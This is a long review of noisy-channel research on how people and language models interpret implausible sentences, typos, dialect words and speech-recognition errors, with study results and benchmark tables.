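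Readers seemed to take this into account. In the first experiment, with 48 participants, they gave literal answers to only about 73% of the implausible object-first sentences, but rarely repaired the subject-first ones. The second experiment, with 74 participants, added passives such as "Der Dackel wurde vom Knochen gegessen" (the dachshund was eaten by the bone), which readers also usually took literally. Swapping the two nouns would have fixed all three types equally well, so readers seem to have considered swapped articles but not swapped nouns.

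Participants might instead have assumed two typing errors, since "der" and "den" differ by only one letter. The fourth experiment tested this by replacing one of the articles with "ein" ("a"), which would take more letter changes to repair. The number of repairs did not reliably fall.

In the fifth experiment, 36 participants answered a question about each implausible sentence and then had to correct it.

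| Implausible sentence | Answers to the question | Corrections that swapped nouns | Corrections that swapped articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | mostly literal | 78% | a few |
| Object first | 53.9% literal | 38% | 48% |
| Passive | mostly literal | 80% | none |

People who had just answered that the bone ate the dachshund usually went on to swap the nouns, even though their answer had suggested they were unwilling to assume the nouns were in the wrong order.

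The researchers argue that the noise model stayed the same and the prior changed. Someone answering a question may suppose that the experimenter wrote the strange sentence on purpose, so the literal reading keeps a reasonable prior. For example, if a sensible message is 100 times as likely as a strange one, but speakers swap nouns in only one sentence in a thousand, the literal reading is about 10 times as likely as a noun swap. If the experimenter asks for a correction, the literal reading is no longer an option, so people can choose the noun swap even though swaps are no more likely than before.

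The third experiment supports this explanation because it changed the prior directly. When half of the sentences were implausible, the 78 participants gave more literal answers than when only 15% were. But the researchers had not predicted the corrections. They had expected people to correct subject-first sentences by swapping articles, which also takes less typing. To explain the object-first corrections, they then added to their account a general preference for keeping a sentence's structure. The account therefore fits the results partly because the researchers adjusted it afterwards.

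Whichever explanation of the mechanism is right, a developer who instructs an assistant to correct users' requests makes it less likely to take a request literally, even when the request contains no error.

### Shortcuts and misreadings

The main rival to the noisy-channel account is the "good enough" account, associated with the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira. It holds that people often skip the full grammatical analysis of a sentence and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the first noun names the doer. These shortcuts usually work, but they can lead people to misunderstand even a simple passive such as "The dog was bitten by the man". On this view, a non-literal answer is the listener's mistake and doesn't involve any inference about the speaker's errors.

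Some of the original English results fit better with the idea that unusual word order causes mistakes. It should be easier to assume that "was" and "by" dropped out than that they slipped in, so people should repair "The ball kicked the girl" more often than "The girl was kicked by the ball". Fang points out that people in fact repaired the second sentence slightly more often.

Defenders of the noisy-channel account can reply that unusual structures are less probable beforehand, which also makes listeners more likely to repair them. They can also point to the German passives. Taking the first noun as the doer would turn "Der Dackel wurde vom Knochen gegessen" ("The dachshund was eaten by the bone") into a sensible sentence about a dachshund eating a bone, yet most answers were literal. A fixed shortcut also doesn't explain why people who had seen swapped words made more swaps. The German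 researchers nonetheless accept that people may use both shortcuts and inference, to different degrees in different kinds of sentence.

Another objection is that people understand the sentence correctly and make a mistake only when they answer the question. Cutter and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Liu and co-authors in which participants gave the usual non-literal answers but then reproduced the sentences with 99% accuracy. This could mean that the question caused the mistakes, but noisy-channel inference predicts the same result, because someone who thinks a speaker left out "to" can still repeat what the speaker said. The result is harder to reconcile with participants having misread the sentences.

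Misreading seems to play some part, though. Cutter and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found that readers were more likely to answer literally the more often they looked at the place where a missing "to" would have been. Looking at a comparable place elsewhere in the sentence had no such effect. But when the sentence had an extra "to", looking at it more often made no reliable difference.

The reading times suggest that people noticed the problem even when they repaired it, since they spent longer on implausible sentences whether their answers were literal or not. Fang describes research on sentences with an accidental second "the", which found that readers who missed the error moved their eyes just as they would over a correct sentence. If people had overlooked the missing "to" in the same way, it should not have slowed them down.

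Other eye-movement evidence for the noisy-channel account has weakened. In a 2009 study, Levy and co-authors found that readers of "The coach smiled at the player tossed the frisbee" tended to look back at "at", as if wondering whether it had been "as". Cutter and co-authors later repeated the study with much more statistical power and found evidence against the effect. People may still work out a speaker's intention by the end of a sentence, but there is less reason to think they track doubts about each word along the way.

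Fang's complaint that the experiments had no real speaker applies less to the transcript and accent studies. In both, participants had a speaker to think about, and evidence about that speaker's likely errors changed their interpretations. Fang also objects that the 2013 noise model cannot explain why participants in the transcript study swapped words so often. Later versions of the account include swaps, and if the task changes the prior as the German researchers propose, that would explain why swaps were so frequent.

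But even these participants could not ask the speaker anything, whereas an unsure assistant can ask the user. A German reader who was unsure whether the dachshund had eaten the bone or the reverse still had to click "ja" or "nein", and someone retyping a transcript had to change the sentence or leave it alone. Their answers show which reading people choose when forced to, but little about how sure they would want to be before sending an invoice or booking a table.

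## Language models on the listeners' test sentences

Researchers began asking language models the questions about candles and daughters within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The answers were hard to predict. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and nobody gives it a prior over messages or a noise model. It might still behave as if it had both, because its training text contains many slips alongside the sensible sentences people meant, or it might take every sentence literally.

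### ChatGPT and the candle

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, on 20 items from the 2013 experiments. They ran each item 1,000 times. The table shows the share of non-literal answers, with people's approximate rates for comparison.

| | "To" seems missing | "To" seems added | Plausible sentences |
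|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92% | 56% | 3% |
| Vicuna | 54% | 47% | 37% |
| People | about 50% | about 40% | close to 0% |

Like people, ChatGPT preferred to assume a missing word rather than an extra one, but its preference was much stronger. If its answers reflected posteriors and the priors were equal in the two cases, they imply that a dropped "to" was about nine times as likely as an added one. The same calculation for people gives a ratio of about 1.5. ChatGPT also repaired more of the implausible sentences overall, 74% compared with 45% for people.

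Vicuna was the less human-like model, even though its overall rate of 50% was closer to the human figure. It misread more than a third of the plausible sentences, and its small preference for missing words was not statistically reliable.

ChatGPT might have learned the effect from the 2013 paper. To check, Cai and colleagues removed the two items they thought most likely to be familiar from published examples, and the result barely changed (92% and 57%).

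A user who typed "The mother gave the candle the daughter" almost certainly left out a word, so repairing such sentences more often than people do, at a rate of 92% rather than 50%, might serve users better. Another test in the same paper gave a more worrying result. The researchers asked ChatGPT questions such as "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?" and told it to reply "wrong" if a question contained an error. (Snoopy is a dog.) It did so for only 13% of questions with a closely related wrong word, such as "cat", and 17% with a more distant one, such as "mouse". Perhaps it corrected "cat" to "dog", or perhaps the word had little effect on its answer. Either way, a user would not have found out about the mistake.

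ChatGPT's answers also depended on the nationality the user claimed. When the simulated user claimed to be American, 46% of ChatGPT's responses to words like "bonnet" fitted the American meaning, compared with 36% when the user claimed to be British. Wu and Cai would call this a speaker-identity effect. The effect faded over the session, which Cai and colleagues say does not happen with people. That would be a weakness in an assistant, since a user's dialect doesn't change during a long conversation.

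Later models did not consistently match people more closely. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, ran ten such experiments on 20 models and about 1,900 people, and scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched the human one. Across all ten, GPT-4o scored about the same as the older GPT-3.5. The largest Llama model improved by about ten points out of 100 between versions 3 and 3.1, while a small Mistral model lost about ten points between its first and third versions. The paper's column labels are inconsistent, so the scores for the implausible sentences alone are hard to use. A high score is also a doubtful goal for an assistant, because people split about evenly on the candle sentence and a model would therefore get full marks for repairing it half the time.

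### Reading while calculating

People rely more on plausibility when they are doing another task at the same time. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) mixes arithmetic into the sentences to test whether language models do the same. One item begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender".

The sentences came from a collection that Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, had built. Each item joined a test sentence, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", to two unrelated clauses. The model then answered a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Only the literal answer counted as correct, so every repair counted as an error. There were three conditions:

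- The model read the sentence without arithmetic.
- The model read the sentence with arithmetic mixed in, and was told to ignore the arithmetic.
- The model solved the arithmetic and then answered the question.

The second condition shows how much of any change comes from the clutter alone. The researchers compared accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences. Accuracy should fall on both if the arithmetic only made reading harder, but the gap in accuracy should widen if it made a model rely more on plausibility.

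Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, relied more on plausibility when they had to calculate. In four of the six sentence types analyzed, their accuracy on implausible sentences was lower in this condition than in the others. The effect was small for o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100% throughout. The other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3) generally did worse when arithmetic was present, whether or not they had to solve it. Emura and Sugawara can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, behaved differently.

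If this carries over to real requests, an assistant may make more false repairs when an odd request appears among pasted figures, even if the assistant doesn't need them.

The researchers also tested people, but only with the easiest sums. They recruited 33 people and kept 14 after applying the same screening as for the models. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points without arithmetic, 3.5 with arithmetic to ignore and 6.4 with arithmetic to solve. These results go in the same direction as those of the three models, but the sample was too small for a statistical test.

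Emura and Sugawara call the shift "rational inference", a term for noisy-channel repair, but they don't commit to a mechanism. To me, GPT-4o's errors look more like the result of a shortcut than of an inference about noise.

In particular, it often misread passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". A reader who went by the order of the main words would make the same mistake, because "bartender blend cocktail" describes a sensible event. A noisy-channel listener should rarely repair such a sentence, and people in the 2013 experiments almost never did.

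A tendency to answer "yes" may also have contributed, since errors were more common when the literal answer was "no". But it can't be the whole explanation, because for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini the gap also widened on questions whose literal answer was "yes", where the wrong answer was "no".

### The sentences left out of the analysis

Emura and Sugawara wanted to analyze only sentences that the models understood without arithmetic, so they dropped any sentence type with an accuracy below 80% in that condition. This removed two of the eight types for every model: double-object sentences, such as "The boy gave the apple the girl", and a similar type, such as "The cook made the bread the man".

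These sentences seem to be missing a "to" or a "for", and a missing word is the error people assume most readily. The analysis therefore leaves out the repairs people make most often, and it can't show whether the models treat missing words as a more likely error than added ones. "Send the invoice the client" is a sentence of this type, so the results are not direct evidence of how these models would read it.

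The low scores could mean that the models were repairing the sentences, as ChatGPT did in 2022. In that case, a sensible inference would have been scored as a failure to understand. The models may instead have confused two adjacent nouns, which is a serious possibility given Asami and Sugawara's results from 304 people. On the four sentence types with three nouns, which include the two dropped types, people answered correctly for 82.3% of the plausible sentences and 80.5% of the implausible ones. Implausibility made almost no difference, so most of their errors were probably not repairs. However, those people had to answer from memory, while the models still had the sentence in their input. Separate model scores for plausible and implausible double-object sentences would help decide between the two explanations.

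The selection criteria also favored models that interpret sentences literally. To be included, a model had to answer at least 70% of the questions about implausible sentences literally when there was no arithmetic, and solve at least 80% of the easiest sums. GPT-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the model behind the 2022 version of ChatGPT, did not meet these requirements. The high accuracy of the remaining seven models is therefore a poor guide to how often language models in general repair sentences.

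### Building the two terms separately

*Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing* (Clark, Vigly and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that performs noisy-channel inference explicitly, rather than testing whether a language model has learned to do it by itself. The program's prior comes from GPT-2, restricted to about 5,000 common words and the words in the test sentences.

In the separate noise model, each intended word either arrives normally or suffers one of five errors. The speaker may skip a word, add one, or replace one with a word that looks similar, a word with a related meaning, or its own singular or plural form. At the starting rates, about two words in three arrive normally, on average, and each kind of error has a probability of about 1 in 15. These rates are assumptions and aren't based on counts of real errors. The program then uses the sentence to revise them.

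There are far too many possible intended sentences to score them all. The program therefore uses Sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps a limited number of hypotheses, called particles, and updates them as each word arrives:

1. Each particle holds one guess about the intended words so far and the errors that affected them.
2. When a new word arrives, the program adds a guess about the intended word to each particle. The guess can be the word received, a word similar to it in form or meaning, or a word that GPT-2 expects at that point.
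3. The program weights each particle by how probable the guess is under GPT-2 and how probable the assumed error is, with a correction for the way it chose the guess.
4. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.
5. After the last word, the share of particles that contain a given sentence approximates that sentence's posterior probability.

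In "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote", some particles have "antidote" as the intended word, which requires no error but is improbable after "amusing". Others have "anecdote", which is much more probable there but requires a slip. If the context raises the probability of "anecdote" by more than the slip lowers it, most particles end up with "anecdote".

The method can discard a good guess too early. *A Model of Approximate and Incremental Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, a companion paper by Clark, Vigly and colleagues, also from 2025, gives the example "The fires were quickly pumped up by the mechanic". "Fires" seems fine at first, so the method may have discarded the particles with the guess "tires" before it reaches "pumped". The program can therefore go back and propose changing an earlier word. It is more likely to accept the change if the new version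 explains the sentence better.

### How well the program matches people

In the companion paper, researchers ran the program, with 64 particles, on sentences from the 2013 experiments. It read plausible sentences literally almost every time, and most of its repairs were to sentences where one word seemed to be missing. The researchers had given skipped and added words the same starting probability, so this preference for missing words came from the size principle. The program draws added words according to their frequency in English, so a common word like "to" is more likely to be added than a rare one. If people do the same, that may partly explain why their preference for missing words is fairly weak.

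Clark and colleagues tested the effect of computing budget by varying the number of particles from 4 to 128 on 504 sentences of the "antidote" kind. With more than eight particles, the program gave words like "antidote" a higher probability than GPT-2 alone did. With 128, the probability was roughly two to four times as high. The program also became more confident about the intended word.

Extra particles did not help when the sentence ended in "hearse", because none of the errors in the noise model turns "anecdote" into "hearse". The program usually kept the literal reading and treated the word as surprising. An assistant that worked this way would take the request for a sourdough speech literally for the same reason.

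More computation did not always make the program more human-like. In "The test of the devices were carried out before packaging", either "test" or "were" could be the mistake. People asked to correct 120 such sentences changed the verb 60% of the time and the subject 29% of the time, with consistent differences between sentences. Going back over the sentence brought the program's preferences closer to theirs, but the match was best after two passes. In the companion paper, the correlation between the program and people was 0.48, compared with 0.83 between two halves of the human group. People evidently use information that the program lacks, although it reached this correlation without training on errors or human answers.

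The program would also need more work before an assistant could use it. It doesn't account for swapped words, allows only one skipped word per sentence, and assumes that every error produces a real word, so it can't handle misspellings such as "goverment".

### Whether predicting words is enough

Clark and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a model trained only to predict the next word makes inferences the way people do. People can reinterpret earlier words, reason explicitly about which errors might have occurred, and put more effort into difficult sentences.

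They also argue that a model trained on ordinary text learns that "anecdote" is likely after "an amusing", but doesn't learn to assign "antidote" a higher probability than other words that don't fit, unless its training text contains enough slips of that kind. Some evidence is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the probabilities from GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not, on their own, reproduce the illusion that "More students have been to Russia than I have" makes sense. Their own predictions worked after they added a noise model.

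These arguments are weaker against a modern assistant than against the raw probabilities of a small model. An assistant has the whole request before it begins to reply, and models like o3-mini work through intermediate steps first, so they can reconsider a word and spend longer on a hard sentence. ChatGPT also showed the preference for missing words without a separate noise model, though Cai and colleagues do not establish how.

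But human-like answers are weak evidence of a human-like process. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people and models on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Many people answer yes when asked whether the man hunted the deer, although the sentence doesn't state this. People answered 37% of such questions correctly, while the best model, o1-preview, answered 78% correctly. Sentence types that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too.

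The usual explanation for people's mistakes is that they first take "the deer" as the thing hunted and never fully abandon that reading. In this experiment, people saw the words one at a time and could not look back. The models received the whole sentence and the question together, yet they made similar mistakes. Prompting them to reason step by step made no significant difference, so the opportunity to reconsider a sentence may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), a review of such comparisons, likewise concludes that models approach human performance on linguistic judgments while processing language in strikingly different ways.

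The process matters for an assistant because two systems can interpret the candle sentence the same way but differ on other sentences. A system that estimates noise should make more repairs for a user who often drops words, and should leave "Write a story in which the ball kicks the girl" alone. A system that simply favors plausible events would treat that user like any other and might change the story so that the girl kicks the ball. Researchers could distinguish these systems by keeping the test sentences fixed and changing the errors around them, as the human experiments did. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Emura and Sugawara tried this.

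The evidence is also dated. The newest models that Emura and Sugawara tested are from spring 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is more recent and tested a related skill, how 25 models and 313 people interpret sentences with "if" in four languages. Someone who hears "If you wash the car, I'll pay you" usually also understands that there will be no pay if the car stays dirty. People drew inferences of this kind more than 88% of the time, while the models tended to keep to the literal meaning. The "if" sentences contained no errors, and a model could take every "if" literally and still supply a missing "to", so these results don't necessarily conflict with ChatGPT's readiness to repair sentences in 2022.

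## Reading requests with typing errors

The sentence about the candle and the daughter contains no misspelled words, so only its meaning suggests an error. Some typing errors leave a string that isn't a word, while others leave a different word, name, number or file path that the user could easily have meant.

| The user types | The user means | What the slip produced |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the attatched report | attached | a non-word |
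| Tell Priya I can now come on Friday | not | another word |
| Send the contract to Dana | Dan | another name |
| Order 51 chairs | 15 | another number |
| Delete backup_2 | backup_3 | another file |

"Attatched" is easy to notice and repair. Hardly anyone types it on purpose, so the literal reading has a prior close to zero, and "attached" is one letter away. In the other rows, the literal reading is plausible and the noise model favors it, so only context can reveal the error. An order for 51 chairs looks wrong if the user has just booked a room for 15 people. An assistant can check whether backup_2 exists, but that doesn't help if both files exist.

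### How misspelling changes the tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word such as "explains" is usually a single token. If the user types "expkains", the software that prepares the text splits it into smaller pieces, perhaps "exp", "k" and "ains". The two spellings look almost the same to a person, but the model receives several tokens that rarely occurred together in its training text instead of one very common token.

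Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) that this splitting causes most of the harm. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on reading, common sense and school math. In some prompts they replaced letters with ones from neighboring keys, and in others they swapped adjacent letters. To a third set they added fillers such as "um", which make a prompt longer but leave its words intact.

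Fillers had almost no effect. With errors in 10% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's math score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with fillers. Across 4,160 cases that the models had answered correctly without errors, the degree of splitting predicted wrong answers much better than the extra length did.

The fragments also received a disproportionate share of the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each token. When the researchers restored the attention pattern from the clean prompt but left the misspelled tokens in place, three of the four models did even worse. Restoring both the attention pattern and the tokens recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Reducing attention to the fragments also hurt performance, which suggests that the models use them to work out the intended word.

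Splitting can't be the whole explanation, though. In a smaller test by the same team, errors typical of scanned text split words more than typing errors did, yet barely lowered accuracy. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model on simple stories, one letter at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided. They then used a second network to break the model's internal state into features, and found that text with every word misspelled activated nearly 30% more features than clean text. The training stories contained no typos, so the misspellings were unfamiliar to the model even without splitting.

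### How much accuracy models lose

Suresh and colleagues also measured how much misspellings lowered larger models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They misspelled words only in the questions and left numerals unchanged. The table shows their results beside those of Zhu and colleagues, who averaged scores across four tests.

| Model | Study | Words with errors | Clean | With errors |
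|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Suresh and colleagues | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Suresh and colleagues | 5% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | Suresh and colleagues | 5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhu and colleagues | 10%, wrong keys | 69.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues | 10%, wrong keys | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Zhu and colleagues | 10%, wrong keys | 90.8% | 81.5% |
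| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Zhu and colleagues | 10%, wrong keys | 90.5% | 75.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost nearly 16 points on MMLU, but it is a small model and a poor guide to how other models perform. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words had errors and only 6 more when 75% did. The first few misspellings should not do more harm than all the later ones, so something else about the altered prompts may have contributed to the first drop.

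A stronger model lost less on the same exam. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2%. They also deleted small words, split and merged words, and added spaces. With the most harmful of these word-level changes on each of six exams, Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4. Larger models start from much higher scores, but they don't always lose fewer points.

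Whether reasoning before answering helps a model handle typos probably depends on the model and the task, and neither of two studies suggests that it removes the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with high reasoning and 9.3 without reasoning. They suggest that early misreadings spread through the longer chain of reasoning, but they gave GPT-5.4 only 100 questions per test, so some of the difference could be chance. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Opus 4.5's average loss, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

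Detecting a typo isn't enough either. Most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos, yet its score fell by almost 5 points. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) tested three models on legal questions with typos in every second, third or fourth word. The models remarked on the typos but still reasoned less well.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and exam questions differ from requests to an assistant. Most users probably also misspell fewer than one word in ten. Scripts put the test errors in random places, whereas people often repeat familiar misspellings such as "recieve", which are common in training text. Real typos may therefore do less harm than the ones in these studies.

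### When another valid word or number appears

In the math problems, 77% of answers that had been correct became wrong when swaps fell on numerals, compared with 33% when they didn't. A swap that turns 15 into 51 creates a different problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Some of the loss in math therefore reflects numbers that can't be recovered from the text, rather than a failure to read the problem.

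The position of an error also matters. Zhu and colleagues used math problems with an irrelevant sentence added, and put errors either in that sentence or in the part needed for the answer. Scores fell by 2.5 points when the errors were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21.0 points when they were in the needed part.

People typing Japanese produce both non-words and wrong words, often from a single slip. They usually enter the sound of a word in Roman letters, and conversion software turns it into Japanese characters. Someone who wants the word for "participation" types "sanka". If they type "sanak", the software produces a meaningless string. If they type "sanka" correctly but pick the wrong conversion, they get the word for "oxidation", which sounds the same.

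In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions.

| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed with Japanese conversion switched on | 60.9% |
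| Letters and digits in the wide Japanese format | 61.0% |

Larger models were not immune. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, fell from 70.8% to 61.5% with wrong keys.

Similar-sounding wrong words did almost no harm, which seems to contradict the idea that valid-word errors are more dangerous. One altered question began "As of 2024 original sin" instead of "As of 2024 currently", then asked which Nintendo console has an eight-button controller. The error is obvious, but the question doesn't depend on those words. The researchers also left the answer choices intact, which gave the models more clues. "Order 51 chairs" has very little of this redundancy, which Shannon described, because nothing else in the request gives the number.

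### Correcting the text first

A developer could run a spelling corrector over each request before the model reads it. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the corrector recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to wrong-key errors. It lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped, because it often chose a real word the writer had not meant. Telling the model to expect noise lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

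They also had the model rewrite the prompt before answering, which recovered half the accuracy lost on math problems with wrong-key typos. On the passage questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the passage's content, but guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

A more careful corrector looked for rare, surprising and unusually fragmented words. It restored the original word 67–70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22–25%, and did not reliably improve accuracy for any model or test. A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo because it removes evidence of the error. For example, if a corrector changes "attatched" to "attacked", the model receives a sentence with no visible misspelling. An assistant that uses a corrector should therefore keep the original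 text as well.

### Recovery inside the model

Models often answer correctly despite the errors. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, looked at what happens inside them when they do. They studied five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and damaged the prompts in four ways:

- deleting words
- replacing words with small function words
- shuffling the letters inside words
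- inserting irrelevant sentences

The correct answer always stayed the same. Deletions and replacements did the most harm, shuffled letters did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least.

Garg and Beck also trained small models on number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", with no errors in the training data. The larger of these models continued half the sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Clark and colleagues doubt that training on ordinary text teaches a model which slips are likely, but Garg and Beck's result suggests that a model can sometimes recover without that knowledge, at least when the pattern is as regular as a number sequence. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised the tolerable level of corruption to 90%, with almost no loss on clean sequences.

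To trace the recovery, the researchers ran a model on a damaged prompt and replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the clean prompt. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the results showed two phases:

1. In the early layers, the replacement mattered most at the positions of the damaged words. In the first layer of the number model, its effect there was about 20 times as large as elsewhere.
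2. In later layers, it mattered more at undamaged positions, and in the end almost entirely at the last one, where the model produces its answer.

So the effect of a damaged word spreads to the rest of the prompt as the model processes it. This spread may not be specific to repairing damaged words, since information from any important word has to reach the last position before it can affect the answer.

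Garg and Beck's more practical finding is that a model's internal state can help predict a wrong answer before the model produces any output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal state as its input, to estimate the risk of a wrong answer from the state after the first block of layers. Its mean AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was 0.78. Given one prompt that the model will get wrong and one that it will get right, the probe assigns the first a higher risk about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

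A developer could use such a probe to decide which inputs to check. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, they caught 16–33% of the failures, compared with about 10% for a random sample of the same size. Between 58% and 77% of the flagged prompts failed. Checking only flagged prompts is more selective than checking every request with a typo. Other probes could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but many damaged prompts don't lead to a wrong answer.

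The prompts in this test were much more damaged than most requests, and between 17% and 47% of them failed, judging by the reported figures. Suppose an assistant fails on only 5% of requests, and flagged requests still fail 2.6 times as often as average, as they did in the study. Then only 13% of flagged requests would be real failures, and the rest of the checks would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable if the check is a second run of the model, but not if it interrupts the user.

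The test also mixed lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so some of the probe's score may come from detecting the worst ones. The probe would probably miss "Order 51 chairs" because the words themselves are not unusual.

### When spelling and style change the advice

Even when a model recovers the meaning of a message, the spelling can still affect its answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the form of patients' messages without changing the medical facts. They gave about 200 written cases to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, and asked each model whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a lab test.

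Typos shifted the answers about managing at home by 7.0 percentage points, and colorful language shifted them by 12.9. The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described a 7–9% increase in advice to stay at home for every kind of change. In the paper itself, typos raised recommendations for less care by only 1.0 point on the home question, which was not statistically reliable, and by 1.9 points on the question about visits, which was. So typos made the advice less consistent, but there is only weak evidence that they made it less cautious.

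Any shift is still a problem, because misspellings are a good reason to expect more misspellings but little evidence of how ill someone is. MIT News also reports that in follow-up work, the same changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) likewise found that gender and language style affected models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer work found a related problem in messages without typos. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices. One was clinical, one described the illness through money and work troubles, and one described it through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the clinical versions correctly, 54.6% of the versions about money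 and work, and 53.1% of those about family and tradition.

In one case the clinical version read "no hallucinations", while the patient in the third version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". The patient denied the symptom clearly, with no errors in the wording. Eight of eleven models chose the right disease when given the clinical wording, but eight of eleven chose a disease defined by visual hallucinations when given the patient's wording.

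Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking closed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model rewrite the account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. Rewriting may work better here than it did for typos because the words are intact and only the style is unfamiliar. But the rewrites sometimes contained invented details, so an assistant using this method could introduce errors. The patients' versions were also written by a model and were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, so they are only a rough substitute for real patients' accounts.

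### Names, dialects and second languages

Typing-error studies can't show how often a model mistakes a correct but unusual word for an error, because the researchers altered the text themselves and counted every alteration as an error. These false corrections may be the more serious problem for users with uncommon names.

In the request "Book a flight for Jhon Pérez", "Jhon" could be a typo for "John" or the passenger's real name. Jhon is an established spelling in Colombia, and a ticket in the name of John might not match his passport. Suppose that among Colombian users, 1 passenger in 1,000 is called Jhon and 30 in 1,000 are called John. Suppose also that people who mean "John" type "Jhon" one time in 200, and people who mean "Jhon" type it correctly 98% of the time. Multiplying the prior by the noise model gives 0.00098 for Jhon and 0.00015 for John, so the literal reading has a probability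 of about 87%.

An assistant whose prior comes from a population where only 1 passenger in 100,000 is called Jhon would put the probability that "Jhon" is correct at about 6%, and would confidently change the name. These numbers are invented, but the rarer a name is in the data behind the prior, the more often an assistant will "correct" it. A passport record or an earlier message from the same user would settle the spelling, and should outweigh general statistics about names.

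An assistant can also mistake a dialect word for a typing error. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it to an earlier time. An assistant that read the word as a misspelling of "postpone" would move the meeting later, the opposite of what the user asked.

Second-language users can also type the word they intended but be mistaken about its meaning. A German speaker might write "Ask the hotel when I become my key", because the German *bekommen* means "get". To interpret this, the assistant needs to know which words German speakers tend to confuse. The usual English meaning is wrong here, and looking for a typing slip won't help, since "become" is several letters away from "get". Gourabathina and colleagues used random typos to represent patients with limited English, but such typos don't test this knowledge.

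Some people misspell words on purpose to get past content filters, so an assistant should apply the same safety checks to its corrected reading of a request as to a request that was spelled correctly.

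## Reading requests that come through speech recognition

Typing errors often produce visible misspellings, such as "attatched", but speech recognition errors usually don't, because the software mostly outputs real words that sound like the ones the user said. *Contrastive and Consistency Learning for Neural Noisy-Channel Model in Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Hwang and Jung, 2024) gives examples from spoken requests to a home assistant. "Brighten the lights a little bit" became "brighten the night for little bit", which is visibly garbled, but "turn up" became "turn off", which is a valid command the user didn't intend.

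Researchers usually measure these mistakes by the word error rate. They add up the wrong, missing and extra words and divide by the number of words the user said. If a system transcribes "turn up" as "turn off", the word error rate is 50%. The measure counts a wrong "um" the same as a wrong name, so a low rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless.

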